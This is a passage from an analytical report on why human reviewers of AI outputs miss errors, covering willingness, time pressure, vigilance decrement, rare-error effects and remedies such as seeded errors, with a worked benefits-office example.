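A 1995 experiment by Schuette and Fazio comes closer to reviewing, because participants judged the quality of research reports on whether the death penalty deters crime. Everyone had plenty of time. Participants who had repeatedly expressed their own view of the death penalty beforehand rated research more favourably if it agreed with them, unless the researchers had told them that their ratings would be made public and compared with those of experts. This suggests that motivation can counteract a strong prior impression when there is time to think, but the experiment didn't test people who had too little time.

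### How oversight researchers divide the conditions

Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight are causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They overlap with willingness and opportunity but are more detailed. Fitting intentions correspond to willingness. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who won't make the necessary effort, for example because they lack motivation or have a conflicting interest, is ineffective even if the other three conditions hold. Causal power and epistemic access cover most of what opportunity means here, namely authority, access and information.

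Self-control is harder to classify. In the MODE model, an exhausted clerk lacks opportunity, because exhaustion uses up mental resources. If opportunity means time, information, access and authority, the clerk may have it and still be unable to concentrate. It seems clearer to treat self-control as a separate condition, because better files won't help a clerk who needs rest.

The four conditions also affect who is to blame for an error. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and that an effective overseer is a responsible one with fitting intentions. On this view, a clerk who could have checked the amount but didn't bother is responsible for the error that got through, while a clerk who had no access to the file is not.

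Gaube and colleagues place willingness, which they explain as tolerance for risk and perceived responsibility, at the intervention stage. This is rather late, because a clerk who doesn't care enough to open the file won't find any problem to act on. They acknowledge elsewhere that a lack of motivation can keep people from noticing relevant signs. They also place effort at the intervention stage, but in much review work, finding out whether anything is wrong takes more effort than intervening. For example, a clerk who knows the right amount can correct a letter in seconds.

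Gaube and colleagues mention organisational obstacles such as productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. These targets reduce both opportunity and willingness, since they leave less time for each output and give reviewers a reason not to look for problems.

Neither framework includes measurements of how much each condition matters. In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) observe that researchers have paid far less attention to self-control and willingness than to the technical and organisational side of oversight.

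### The argument in steps

The reasoning behind the claim has three premises:

1. Checking an output closely costs effort.
2. People make that effort only if they are willing and able to.
3. When they don't make it, they judge the output by cues such as how plausible it looks or how well the system has done before.

A reviewer who lacks willingness or opportunity will therefore tend to miss errors that don't show up in those cues. The clerk may still catch a garbled sentence, but not a wrong amount in a well-written letter.

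The effort needed to check AI output varies a lot with the kind of work. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated firms, contrasts two kinds. Checking takes much less effort than doing the work from scratch when a system copies fields from a document, but nearly as much as deciding the case oneself when the work is mostly judgment. If people review everything, a tool can therefore save money on the first kind of work but not on the second.

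The premise about willingness and ability is the most open to doubt, because people also check things out of habit, or because the software won't let them continue until they have opened the file. A clerk who always opens the file before reading the letter may not need much motivation to do so on any given day. But the clerk still has to compare the two amounts, and may close the file out of habit without comparing them.

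The MODE experiments support the third premise, at least for general impressions. The premise also fits the interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* who stopped checking closely once the system seemed to be doing well.

### A rule for when a check pays

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that over-reliance results from a strategic choice and is not inevitable in human thinking. They borrow a framework from behavioural economics in which people weigh, perhaps subconsciously, the drawbacks of a mental strategy, such as effort and time, against its benefits, such as better performance or a reward. This could explain why earlier studies often found that explanations didn't reduce over-reliance. If checking an output takes as much effort with the explanation as without it, people have no new reason to check.

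A simple version of this comparison can be written as an inequality. A reviewer should check an output when

p × d × B > c,

where p is the chance of an error as the reviewer perceives it, d is the chance that a check would find the error, B is what finding it is worth to the reviewer, and c is the cost of the check. The reviewer pays c every time but gains B only if there is an error and the check finds it, which happens with probability p × d.

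Suppose d is 0.6, B is 5 and c is 0.20, with B and c in the same units. If the clerk thinks that 10 per cent of letters are wrong, the expected benefit of a check is 0.10 × 0.6 × 5 = 0.30, which is more than c, so the check is worthwhile. If the clerk thinks that 1 per cent are wrong, the expected benefit is only 0.03, so the check is not worthwhile. The break-even error rate is c / (d × B), or about 6.7 per cent.

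The reasons that Dissanayake and colleagues heard for lighter or closer checking mostly fit this rule. Higher stakes increase B, lack of time increases c, and confidence in the system lowers p. Interest in the task also played a part, probably by making the effort feel smaller.

The cues in the third premise can also affect the decision whether to check. A fluent letter or a long run of good ones lowers p before the clerk has looked at any evidence, so the clerk may skip the check because of the cue and then rely on the same cue to judge the letter.

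The rule leaves out what happens after the reviewer finds an error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a more detailed model in which a worker who detects an AI error must put in the effort to redo the task. If correcting a letter takes the clerk effort equivalent to 2, finding an error is worth only 3 to the clerk instead of 5. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the check is then worth 0.18, less than the effort it takes. Reviewers may therefore avoid looking for errors partly because they would have to correct them.

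The rule also assumes that the reviewer accepts whatever they don't check. *PA-User* (2026) simulates people reading AI-generated content and also lets them discard an item unread. This matters when p is high, because a clerk who expects nearly every draft to be wrong may sensibly write the letter from scratch.

### Three reviewers

Suppose a motivated clerk has ten seconds to review each letter, but comparing a letter with its file takes a minute. The clerk can read the letter but can't do the check that would reveal a wrong amount. The review is superficial even though the clerk isn't disengaged, and more motivation won't change this. If the ten seconds is an average rather than a limit on each letter, the clerk could check one letter in six properly and sign the other five unread. That would be a better use of the time if the clerk can tell which letters are risky, but the manager would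 have to accept that most letters go out unchecked.

Letting another AI system do the checking does not solve the problem either. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that where a person remains accountable, someone has to verify that system's checking too. If they also delegate this step, someone has to verify the result again, until the chain ends with a human reviewer whose capacity is limited.

A clerk may have a free afternoon but believe that nothing will change whatever they report. For this clerk B is zero, so a check isn't worth making at any error rate. The simulated user in *PA-User* likewise accepts everything when the stakes are zero. More time wouldn't help the clerk, and the remedy depends on whether the clerk is right. If the office does ignore objections, the clerk lacks authority, and low willingness is a reasonable response. If the office acts on objections but never tells the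 clerk, telling the clerk what happened may be enough.

A keen reviewer with time but no expertise is the most awkward case for the claim. Someone who can't read code may spend an hour attentively reviewing an agent's program. This reviewer is willing and has time, access and authority, yet d is close to zero. Willingness and opportunity can therefore produce attention without detection. Sterz and colleagues' framework handles this case better because epistemic access includes knowing enough to recognise the risk. They don't list competence as a separate condition, since it works by making the other conditions easier to meet.

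Such a reviewer's next step probably depends on whether they know their own limits. If they overestimate d, they will carry on with checks that can't find the error, as many of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did. If they realise that their checks find nothing, the rule predicts that they will stop checking, so a lack of expertise can lead to disengagement.

### Lapses that nobody chooses

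One objection is that the rule describes a choice, whereas people often stop paying attention without choosing to. Sterz and colleagues describe an overseer of autonomous vehicles whose mind wanders because the job is so dull, not because the overseer has decided that watching isn't worthwhile. Some of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees noticed their lapses only after something had gone wrong.

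Vasconcelos and colleagues could reply that the weighing needn't be conscious. This partly answers the objection, since people can respond to low stakes without thinking about them. But if every lapse counts as the result of a subconscious calculation, the rule can't be wrong and explains nothing. A better test is whether the lapse responds to p, B or c. If a reviewer starts to concentrate as soon as the stakes rise, the rule describes the lapse reasonably well. The problem is self-control when the reviewer badly wants to concentrate and still drifts off, as can happen in the vigilance decrement that comes with watching for rare events for a long time.

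The objection limits the claim but doesn't refute it. Willingness and opportunity may be necessary for careful review, but they aren't sufficient, because the reviewer must also be able to stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues suggest that training might help people notice sooner when their attention is slipping. They also recommend designing the job to be motivating and not too demanding, which seems more promising for work that almost anyone would find dull.

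### How lack of opportunity can wear down willingness

Even if willingness and opportunity are separate conditions, an organisation may not be able to fix them separately, because a lack of opportunity could gradually destroy willingness. A new clerk who has ten seconds per letter may try hard at first, find that careful checking is impossible, and stop caring about it. If the office later allows a minute per letter, the clerk may still sign after ten seconds.

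In their overview of what helps and hinders oversight, Sterz and colleagues say that exhaustion usually weakens fitting intentions as well as self-control and epistemic access. They also point out that badly designed jobs can lead people to stop trying to stay informed. Accountability, in their view, can help or hinder oversight. Having to explain their decisions may make reviewers more careful, but reviewers who have to file a report after every override may let doubtful outputs pass because they lack a good explanation.

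These suggestions are plausible, but they come from a conceptual paper, and the MODE experiments can't show whether they are right. Sanbonmatsu and Fazio set motivation and time pressure independently. This is a good way to show that both matter, but it can't show whether months of time pressure would reduce motivation. To find out, researchers could give overworked reviewers more time and measure how soon, if at all, they start opening the files again.

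The objection is consistent with the claim that reviewers need both conditions, but it makes it risky to infer that a clerk who is indifferent now always was. A manager who replaces the clerk but keeps the ten-second limit may have another indifferent clerk within a few months. Willingness can also affect opportunity, since a willing reviewer is more likely to ask for the missing file or complain about the limit.

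### When a light check is reasonable

The rule implies that people should sometimes check very little. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming a code change as a cost-benefit decision, and argues that when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, shallow review becomes rational even for someone who intends to be careful. Sterz and colleagues similarly accept that turning to other tasks is rational when a system works reliably.

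Reviewers can also choose how thoroughly to check, which the simple rule leaves out. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which an AI model reviewed drafts by another AI model and could look up the evidence for individual lines. The reviewer caught 32 per cent of the defective drafts with one look-up, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine, which covered every line. Each figure comes from 25 defective drafts, and the test is not direct evidence about people, but the figures can illustrate how the best amount of checking depends on the error rate. The table shows the value of a check after deducting an invented 0.05 per look-up, using these detection rates and a B of 5.

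| Look-ups | Detection rate | 1% of drafts wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | −0.03 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 48% | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 100% | −0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

If 1 per cent of drafts are wrong, the reviewer's best choice is not to check at all. At 10 per cent, a single look-up is best, although it misses about two thirds of the wrong drafts. At 20 per cent, checking every line is best. The AI reviewer made more look-ups when its instructions stated a higher error rate, about 2.2 more each time the rate rose by a factor of 2.7, though its behaviour didn't match the paper's model exactly.

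A light check, or none, can therefore be reasonable for the reviewer, as the objection says, without being reasonable for everyone else. B is the value to the reviewer of catching an error, and a claimant who loses a month's rent has far more at stake than the clerk who signed the letter. If B were 50 instead of 5, one look-up would be worthwhile even at an error rate of 1 per cent. This gap exists even if the clerk reasons perfectly, though an employer can try to narrow it, for instance by paying for caught errors.

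Disengagement can therefore be rational. A clerk who never thinks a letter is worth checking will sign every one unread, and is still disengaged even if the reasoning is sound.

A clerk who never checks also gets no new evidence about p, the error rate. If a system update raised it from 1 to 10 per cent, checking would become worthwhile by the clerk's own standard, but the clerk would not find out unless the errors came back as complaints. Occasional checks are therefore worth more than the rule implies, because they can show that more checking is needed.

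Light checking is easier to defend when the reviewer knows which outputs to concentrate on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76 per cent, one required human review of 39.2 per cent and the other of 29.6 per cent. Average accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how much checking a system needs. *The Checking Problem* recommends asking vendors whether a system can detect its own errors and whether a reviewer can trace its citations. A system that flags its doubtful letters gives the clerk a different p for each one, and traceable citations make each check easier.

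## Repetitive review, rare errors and effects the reviewer never sees

Review work can wear people down even if they start out willing and have enough time. In the benefits office, the letters are much alike, nearly all of them are right, and the clerk seldom hears what became of a correction. Monotony and seldom seeing the effects of their corrections mainly make people care less about checking. When errors are rare, people also miss a larger share of them, even when they are trying to find them.

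### Checking an AI model's grading

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes four earlier workshops run by some of the researchers who followed the statistics tutors. Twelve computer scientists and psychologists took part, all of whom had marked student work before. They had 20 minutes to check the points an AI model had given to 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

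Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the model's. They later judged this inefficient, because they did all the work of marking and then had to compare as well. Some felt useless, bored or tired. One concentrated on answers with full marks, where the only possible correction was to take points away, and felt bad about it afterwards. Another member of the same group looked for students whom the model might have failed by mistake, and had a better time than the others. This is only one person's report, but it suggests that the same task can feel different depending on what the reviewer hopes to achieve.

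The researchers related what they heard to SMART, a general model of work design that Parker and Knight published in 2024. It names five characteristics of good work:

- **Stimulating** work draws on a variety of skills and seems worthwhile to the person doing it.
- **Mastery** means that people know what their role is, understand the system they work with and find out how well they are doing.
- **Autonomous** work leaves people some control over how and when they do it.
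- **Relational** work connects people with their colleagues and with those whom the work affects.
- **Tolerable** work has a manageable load and doesn't conflict with a person's other duties.

Stimulation and relationships mostly affect willingness, while a tolerable load mostly affects opportunity. Mastery affects both, because a clerk who never learns which corrections were right gets no better at spotting errors and loses a reason to look for them. The effect of role confusion was visible in the workshops, where participants who were supposed to oversee the grading slipped back into doing it. When they designed their own interface, two of the four groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer.

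SMART comes from research on motivation and job satisfaction, so it can't by itself show that satisfied reviewers catch more errors. A 20-minute task also can't show what happens to reviewers over months.

### Three months of reading chat logs

Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors for a full lecture period, in which 159 students had 2,493 interactions with the AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to read at least five conversations a week, which comes to about 480 for the group over twelve weeks, so the tutors could leave most of the assistant's work unread. A researcher sat in on twelve weekly meetings. The tutors also filled in four questionnaires and attended two workshops, one after six weeks and one after twelve. None of the researchers helped run the course, which should have made it easier for the tutors to complain.

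The tutors complained mostly about repetition. Six raised it in the first workshop and all eight in the second, using words such as "boring" and "tedious". They brought up the oversight task less and less in the weekly meetings as the term went on.

The tutors considered the demands manageable overall, although some conversations were long and some decisions were hard. But they doubted whether the work was worth the effort. One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", since a tutor's job is to help students. Cutting the quota from five conversations to three would have saved this tutor some time without making the remaining three seem any more useful.

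The tutors' biggest worry in the first workshop was that they couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. For most of the term it didn't, because the lecturer wanted to examine the quality of the feedback before exposing students to any changes based on it. The assistant changed only once, in week 9, when the researchers turned the tutors' recurring complaints into new instructions, mainly to keep its explanations of context short and to give away less in its hints.

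### What the six changes achieved

The new instructions arrived together with five new functions in the tutors' interface.

| Change | What it offered | How the tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Choosing chats by features such as their length | Seven of the eight valued the control, but the work still felt repetitive |
| Peer sharing | Posting a chat with a comment for the other tutors | Gave them a sense of community |
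| Feedback inbox | Comments on the feedback they had given | Welcome, but too infrequent |
| Change in the assistant | Seeing it behave differently after their feedback | Welcome, but it happened only once |
| Student messaging | Writing to a student about a mistake | A more direct way to intervene, but students couldn't reply |
| Save for later | Setting a chat aside | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to talk cases over with colleagues |

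The filter and peer sharing were the clearest successes. Between the two workshops, the tutors' ratings of their own mastery also rose in seven cases and stayed the same in one.

Other ratings were less encouraging. Although the tutors praised peer sharing, all but one rated the task as just as relational as before or less so. Faas and colleagues suspect that having some contact with peers made the tutors notice how little of it the task offered. Ratings of tolerability fell somewhat, perhaps because the tutors had more coursework of their own towards the end of term. All six changes came at once, nobody kept the old interface for comparison, and the tutors had only about three weeks with the new one, so we can't tell from the ratings what any single change did.

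The uncertainty about impact persisted because most of the changes didn't address its cause. A better inbox can't show a consequence that hasn't occurred. Faas and colleagues conclude that interface design can't compensate for the lack of a path from the reviewer's intervention back to the system and the people it affects.

Acting on the feedback immediately would have caused another problem, because the tutors disagreed about what the assistant should do. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat and its opposite as a problem in another. Applying such feedback directly would have given the assistant contradictory guidance. Faas and colleagues argue that somebody, such as the teaching team, must first decide how the assistant should behave and take responsibility for that decision.

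A benefits office has an easier task here because rules set the correct benefit amount. It could tell the clerk each month which corrections proved right and how much money they saved claimants, without changing the AI system.

Some tutors also found meaning in learning from the assistant's answers, which they could do whether or not their feedback had any effect. Faas and colleagues see a risk in this, because a tutor who learns from the assistant what a good explanation looks like may come to judge the assistant by its own standard.

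### From boredom to missed errors

The field study recorded how the work felt to the tutors, but not how many of the assistant's errors they caught, which would have been very hard to measure without an agreed standard for what counted as an error. A bored tutor may still read carefully out of a sense of duty. The questionnaires also complicate the account from the workshops, since they showed no clear difference in stimulation between overseeing the assistant and the rest of the tutoring job.

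The link from boredom to lighter checking therefore rests on other evidence, mostly self-reports. Users interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that how closely they checked depended partly on their interest in the task. Dull review work therefore plausibly makes people less willing to check, but it is unknown how many errors get through as a result.

### The vigilance decrement

The tutors had plenty to object to, but a programmer who watches a coding agent all afternoon may see nothing go wrong. According to Faas and colleagues, live monitoring is mostly uneventful, so attention drifts, whereas reading large numbers of logs is more eventful but also more repetitive.

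*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces research on uneventful monitoring to Mackworth's 1948 laboratory studies, in which people became less likely to detect brief targets the longer they had been on the task, a decline called the vigilance decrement. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* recounts that Mackworth's operators watched a simulated radar-type display for infrequent signals, and their accuracy dropped markedly within the first 30 minutes. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* stresses that the decline often happens against the person's will.

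It is less clear whether people lose sensitivity or raise their criterion, demanding more evidence before reporting a target. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that many of the usual tasks can't distinguish the two because they produce so few false alarms.

Suppose a watcher at first detects 80 per cent of targets and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of other events, which gives a d′ of about 3.17. An hour later, the watcher detects 70 per cent of targets. If the false-alarm rate is still 1 per cent, d′ has fallen to 2.85 and the watcher has lost sensitivity. If the false-alarm rate has fallen to 0.4 per cent, d′ is unchanged and the watcher has merely become more cautious. In 200 events without a target, the two cases differ by only about one false alarm.

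A watcher who has lost sensitivity probably needs a rest, but one who has become too cautious about raising doubtful cases might improve if a supervisor made it easier to raise them.

Mackworth's signals were also gone within moments, whereas a letter stays on the clerk's screen until the clerk moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes this distinction between classic vigilance tasks, where signals are fleeting, and medical screening, where experts can study an image for as long as they choose. The vigilance decrement is therefore most relevant to people who watch an AI agent while it is acting.

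### Why people miss rare targets

The clerk's work is closer to baggage screening, in which the images are static and very few contain a threat. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the share of missed targets quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent. Targets can be even rarer in real screening. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, about three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer.

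*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people may miss 40 per cent or more of targets that appear in a tenth of searches or fewer. It also cites miss rates as high as 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners. Those last two figures don't isolate the effect of rarity, because real tumours and hidden weapons are also hard to see. But when researchers test for that effect, they find that professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare.

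Searchers may miss rare targets because they give up sooner, demand more evidence before reporting one, or no longer look at the features that mark it. A clerk who has seen hundreds of letters with the right amount and deadline might similarly confirm the amount and then sign without looking at the deadline. However, comparing two numbers isn't visual search, so the size of the effect may be quite different.

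Several findings suggest that more effort alone won't remove the problem. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list earlier attempts to make people search more thoroughly by forcing them to wait before answering, or by using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. Neither eliminated the effect. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rarity influenced people's search more strongly than reward when the two conflicted, but people still found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal.

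### Does rarity act through mind wandering?

A recent experiment challenges the idea that rarity affects even people who are concentrating. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays online for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 per cent of displays for one group and 50 per cent for the other. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else.

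People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and the group with rare targets missed more of them. Once the statistical models accounted for mind wandering, target rarity added little to the prediction of accuracy. Dewis and colleagues still conclude that rarity acts largely through mind wandering but probably also has some direct effect.

There are two more reasons for caution. On displays without a target, the group with rare targets did not clearly report more mind wandering. Participants didn't know before searching whether a display contained a target, so if rarity makes minds wander, the difference should appear on those displays too. Participants' answers may also partly reflect the result of the search. Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback so that errors wouldn't influence the answers, but finding a T is itself feedback, and someone who has just found one may be more inclined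 to report having concentrated.

Mind wandering alone doesn't explain the response times either. When there was no target, people in the rare-target group answered faster, whereas people whose minds had wandered answered more slowly. The faster answers look more like giving up early.

The searchers may have been willing even if mind wandering explains most of the misses. People can lack self-control while wanting to do well, as Sterz and colleagues' bored vehicle overseer shows. But some of Dewis and colleagues' participants may not have cared much about the thousandth display, for which they earned less than a penny.

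### Reliance that builds up with a reliable system

A reliable AI system rarely makes errors, which gives reviewers a good record to trust. They can then become complacent, as did the flight-simulation participants whose automation was constantly reliable.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports a similar result from his own research on AI assistance. Systems built for immediate efficiency, especially those that gave direct answers instead of supporting deliberation, were associated with greater reliance over time. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

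If the finding holds for the benefits office, a clerk who has received finished letters for months is at greater risk of missing an error than one who has had to enter the amount from the file. Spatola recommends testing whether users can still detect a system's failures after repeated exposure to it. The office could learn little from a test in the first week about how well clerks would detect errors in the sixth month.

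People can also miss errors in AI outputs without months of habituation. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer for its user. With the existing display, a long list of the agent's steps interspersed with summaries, they missed small errors that had a large impact. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The studies compared ways of presenting the agent's work, so they do not show how detection changes as errors become rarer. For AI outputs, the argument about rare errors still depends largely on evidence from visual search.

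### Telling repetition from rarity

Repetitive work and rare errors often occur together, but they don't have to. A clerk who checks letters that are all alike, one in five of them wrong, may be bored and care little, yet errors keep turning up. A clerk whose cases are all different, with one letter in 500 wrong, may find the files fascinating and still overlook the one wrong amount, because nothing in the past month has suggested that amounts can be wrong.

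More varied work and feedback on the effects of corrections should help the first clerk. They may do little for the second, who needs either a reason to expect errors or a system that flags the doubtful letters. Rare errors can also make reviewers less willing to check, since a check is worth less to them when an error is unlikely. But a manager who treats every missed rare error as a sign of indifference will sometimes blame a clerk who was trying.

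The evidence on repetition consists of vivid accounts from real reviewers, with no detection rates. Many experiments have measured how rarity affects detection rates, but most used letters on a screen or images of bags.

### Seeded errors as a remedy

Planting known errors makes errors less rare for the reviewer. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods against the rare-target effect, and only one increased the detection of rare targets. That method gave people short bursts of searches with many targets, then told them whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms.

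Becker and colleagues tested whether scattering the planted targets through the work would be as effective. In their first experiment, 102 students searched 250 displays, 10 per cent of which contained a target, once without help and once with 50 extra displays that came with feedback. Some students received the extra displays in one burst, and half of these displays contained a target. Other students received them at random points, and all of them contained a target. Both methods improved detection in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

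In a later experiment, 81 students looked for either a T or an O. One letter made up 80 per cent of the planted targets and the other 20 per cent.

| Share of real targets found | Without planted targets | With planted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Letter planted often | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Letter planted seldom | 66.9% | 69.9% |
| Both letters | 68.7% | 74.4% |

The three-point gain for the letter the researchers seldom planted could easily be due to chance. In another of the experiments, eye tracking showed that planted targets drew people's eyes to shapes that resembled them, which may explain why the benefit was so specific. An office that plants only wrong amounts may therefore make its clerks better at finding wrong amounts but not wrong deadlines.

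Feedback on the planted targets was not essential. Becker and colleagues think the method works mainly by making people believe targets are more common. They still recommend feedback because, without it, people who overlook a planted target don't learn that it was there. Students who got feedback were more accurate overall, but their advantage did not reliably differ between the blocks with and without planted targets. It may therefore partly reflect who happened to be in that group.

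When real errors are few, seeding takes a lot of reviewing time for each additional error caught. Suppose a clerk reviews 1,000 letters, 10 of which are wrong, and the office adds one seeded error for every five letters, the same proportion as in the first experiment. At a minute each, the 200 added letters take more than three hours. If detection rises from 68.7 to 74.4 per cent, the clerk catches about half an error more on average. If a second clerk with the same unaided detection rate spent that time rechecking 200 of the original letters at random, they would catch about 0.4 of an error that the first had missed, so the two methods catch nearly the same number of additional errors. Fewer seeds might work almost as well, but these experiments don't show how few are enough.

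False alarms could easily cancel out the gain. With 990 correct letters, each percentage point added to the false-alarm rate means about ten more needless objections. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase, but their task involved telling an L from a T, which few people confuse, whereas benefits letters contain many correct amounts that look odd.

Airport security screening is the best-known example of seeding in daily work. Threat Image Projection, which many countries require, inserts pictures of fictitious weapons or explosives into X-ray images of real bags and immediately notifies screeners who detect one that it was not real. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system had higher detection rates than those without it, and screeners found their work more engaging. It's hard to say how much of the difference comes from the planted threats, because airports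 that adopt such a system may differ in other ways and the performance data are secret.

In breast screening, the alternative to catch trials, or planted cases, is to have two people read every image. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that catch trials did not improve sensitivity over double reading. Double reading is also costly, and studies disagree about whether it reduces the rare-target effect.

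Seeded errors also don't show reviewers the effects of their work. Catching one helps no claimant, and a reviewer who already doubts that the work matters may resent spending time on made-up mistakes. The office must also make sure that no seeded letter goes out. But even where seeding improves detection only slightly, it gives the office a regular measurement of the reviewer's attention. Becker and colleagues suggest that scattered targets could show when a person's performance drops and a break is due.

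### Rotation and breaks

The case for rotating reviewers between tasks is mostly an inference from the vigilance decrement. If detection falls markedly within half an hour of watching a live display, then a person watching an agent should hand over or take a break before their attention declines very far. But rotation requires the organisation to train more people, each handover interrupts the watch, and the new person may not know what the agent did ten minutes earlier.

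Rotating reviewers to other work looks less promising as a remedy for repetition. The tutors already combined oversight with teaching and marking, and had to read only five conversations a week, yet they found reviewing a chore. Long stretches of review therefore can't have been the main cause. Moving the tutors to other work more often would have left them just as unsure whether their feedback mattered.

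Rotation may still suit a clerk who signs letters all day. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* suggests combining a mundane oversight task with other work when the interface can't make it more stimulating. The researchers did not test this, and the errors would be just as rare.

### Letting reviewers choose their cases

The conversation filter reduced the monotony of the tutors' work the most, because it let them focus on the chats they found most stimulating. It also requires few resources. But the chats that interest a reviewer may not be much more likely to contain errors than the others.

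The workshop participants chose which answers to check for different reasons. Some picked extreme cases, such as answers with no points or full points, because they expected the AI model to do worse on them. Others wanted to protect students who had narrowly failed. Some suggested checking the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. The first two approaches direct attention to what the reviewers saw as the greatest risks, though nobody tested whether the model made more mistakes in extreme cases. The last approach makes the work more pleasant but could leave the worst errors unread.

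Suppose that 100 chats contain 12 errors and a tutor has time to review 20 chats. A random sample would include 2.4 errors on average. If the tutor instead picks the 20 most interesting chats and they contain five errors, the tutor can find about twice as many. If the assistant's mistakes are mostly in dull exchanges about notation and the interesting chats contain only one, the tutor can find less than half as many as in a random sample. The tutor can't tell which is the case from the chosen chats alone.

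An organisation can assign some cases at random and let the reviewer choose the rest, then check whether the error rates differ. For example, a tutor reviewing AI chats could read ten random chats and ten chosen ones each week, and the teaching team could compare the two groups after a term. The tutor keeps some control, but half of the reading remains as repetitive as before.

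## Time limits and the volume of outputs

An AI system can produce work much faster than a person can check it, so even a reviewer who wants to be careful may run out of time. A hurried reviewer can open fewer files, stop checking sooner, or accept the AI's answer. Which of these they do depends partly on the kind of time pressure.

### Deadlines, quotas, queues and other duties

Suppose a clerk has a working day of 420 minutes to review 600 letters, or 42 seconds each, but needs four minutes to compare a letter properly with its file. If the software enforces a 42-second deadline for each letter, the clerk cannot save time on easy letters to spend on hard ones, and so has little reason to open any file.

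With a daily quota of 600 letters, a clerk can spend less time on easy letters and more on hard ones. But a clerk who has fallen behind by late in the day may have only seconds for each remaining letter.

Even if nobody sets a quota, a queue forms when 600 letters arrive every day and the clerk can carefully check only 105. The backlog grows by 495 letters a day, and after five days it is 2,475 letters, or nearly 24 days' work. Careful checking now keeps claimants waiting, and the clerk cannot clear the queue by being more diligent. The clerk will probably start checking less thoroughly, unless a manager finds more reviewers or lets some letters go out unreviewed.

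Other duties put reviewers under pressure even when nobody limits their review time. A programmer who spends an hour checking an agent's work has an hour less for their own, and may put off the check until just before a release. This pressure varies with the job. The statistics tutors, who also taught and marked, considered their oversight load manageable overall.

### Experiments with timers

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to expect hurried people to side with the AI system. People often start from the first answer they see, which for reviewers is usually the AI system's, and adjust it as they think. Under time pressure, they may stop adjusting sooner.

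To test this, Swaroop and colleagues gave people logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens, using a list of rules and each alien's symptoms. An AI system recommended a medicine and gave a reason. It recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 per cent of the time, and a wrong one 20 per cent of the time. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that participants followed, which is slightly broader than accepting wrong outputs.

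In the second experiment, 316 people recruited online worked on the puzzles for 20 minutes. Some saw a countdown for the session and a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. The others saw no timers. Participants also differed in when they saw the AI system's answer.

| When participants saw the AI's answer | Over-reliance without timers | Over-reliance with timers | Seconds per puzzle without timers | Seconds per puzzle with timers |
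|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before answering | 41% | 59% | 76 | 41 |
| After giving their own answer | 36% | 44% | 79 | 55 |
| A random mix, including no AI help | 50% | 44% | 76 | 54 |

Only the increase from 41 to 59 per cent was clear. It occurred in the arrangement most like ordinary review, where the reviewer starts from a finished output.

Average accuracy in that arrangement fell only from 77 to 74 per cent under time pressure, compared with a fall from 66 to 51 per cent among people who worked without AI help. Hurried participants followed the AI system more often, but it was usually right, and choosing an inferior medicine still earned half a point. On average, the AI system protected hurried participants from mistakes. But they were worse at catching the AI system's mistakes, which is a reviewer's job, and an employer who looked only at average accuracy could miss this.

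Asking people to answer before they see the AI system's answer may help some of them. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into those who over-relied more and those who over-relied less. Under time pressure, those who over-relied more scored 55 per cent on hard puzzles when they saw the system's answer at once, and 70 per cent when they had to answer first. The analysis was exploratory, and answering first also took longer. In a benefits office, reviewers would have to work out the amount before reading the letter, which is hardly possible in 42 seconds.

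### When time pressure did little

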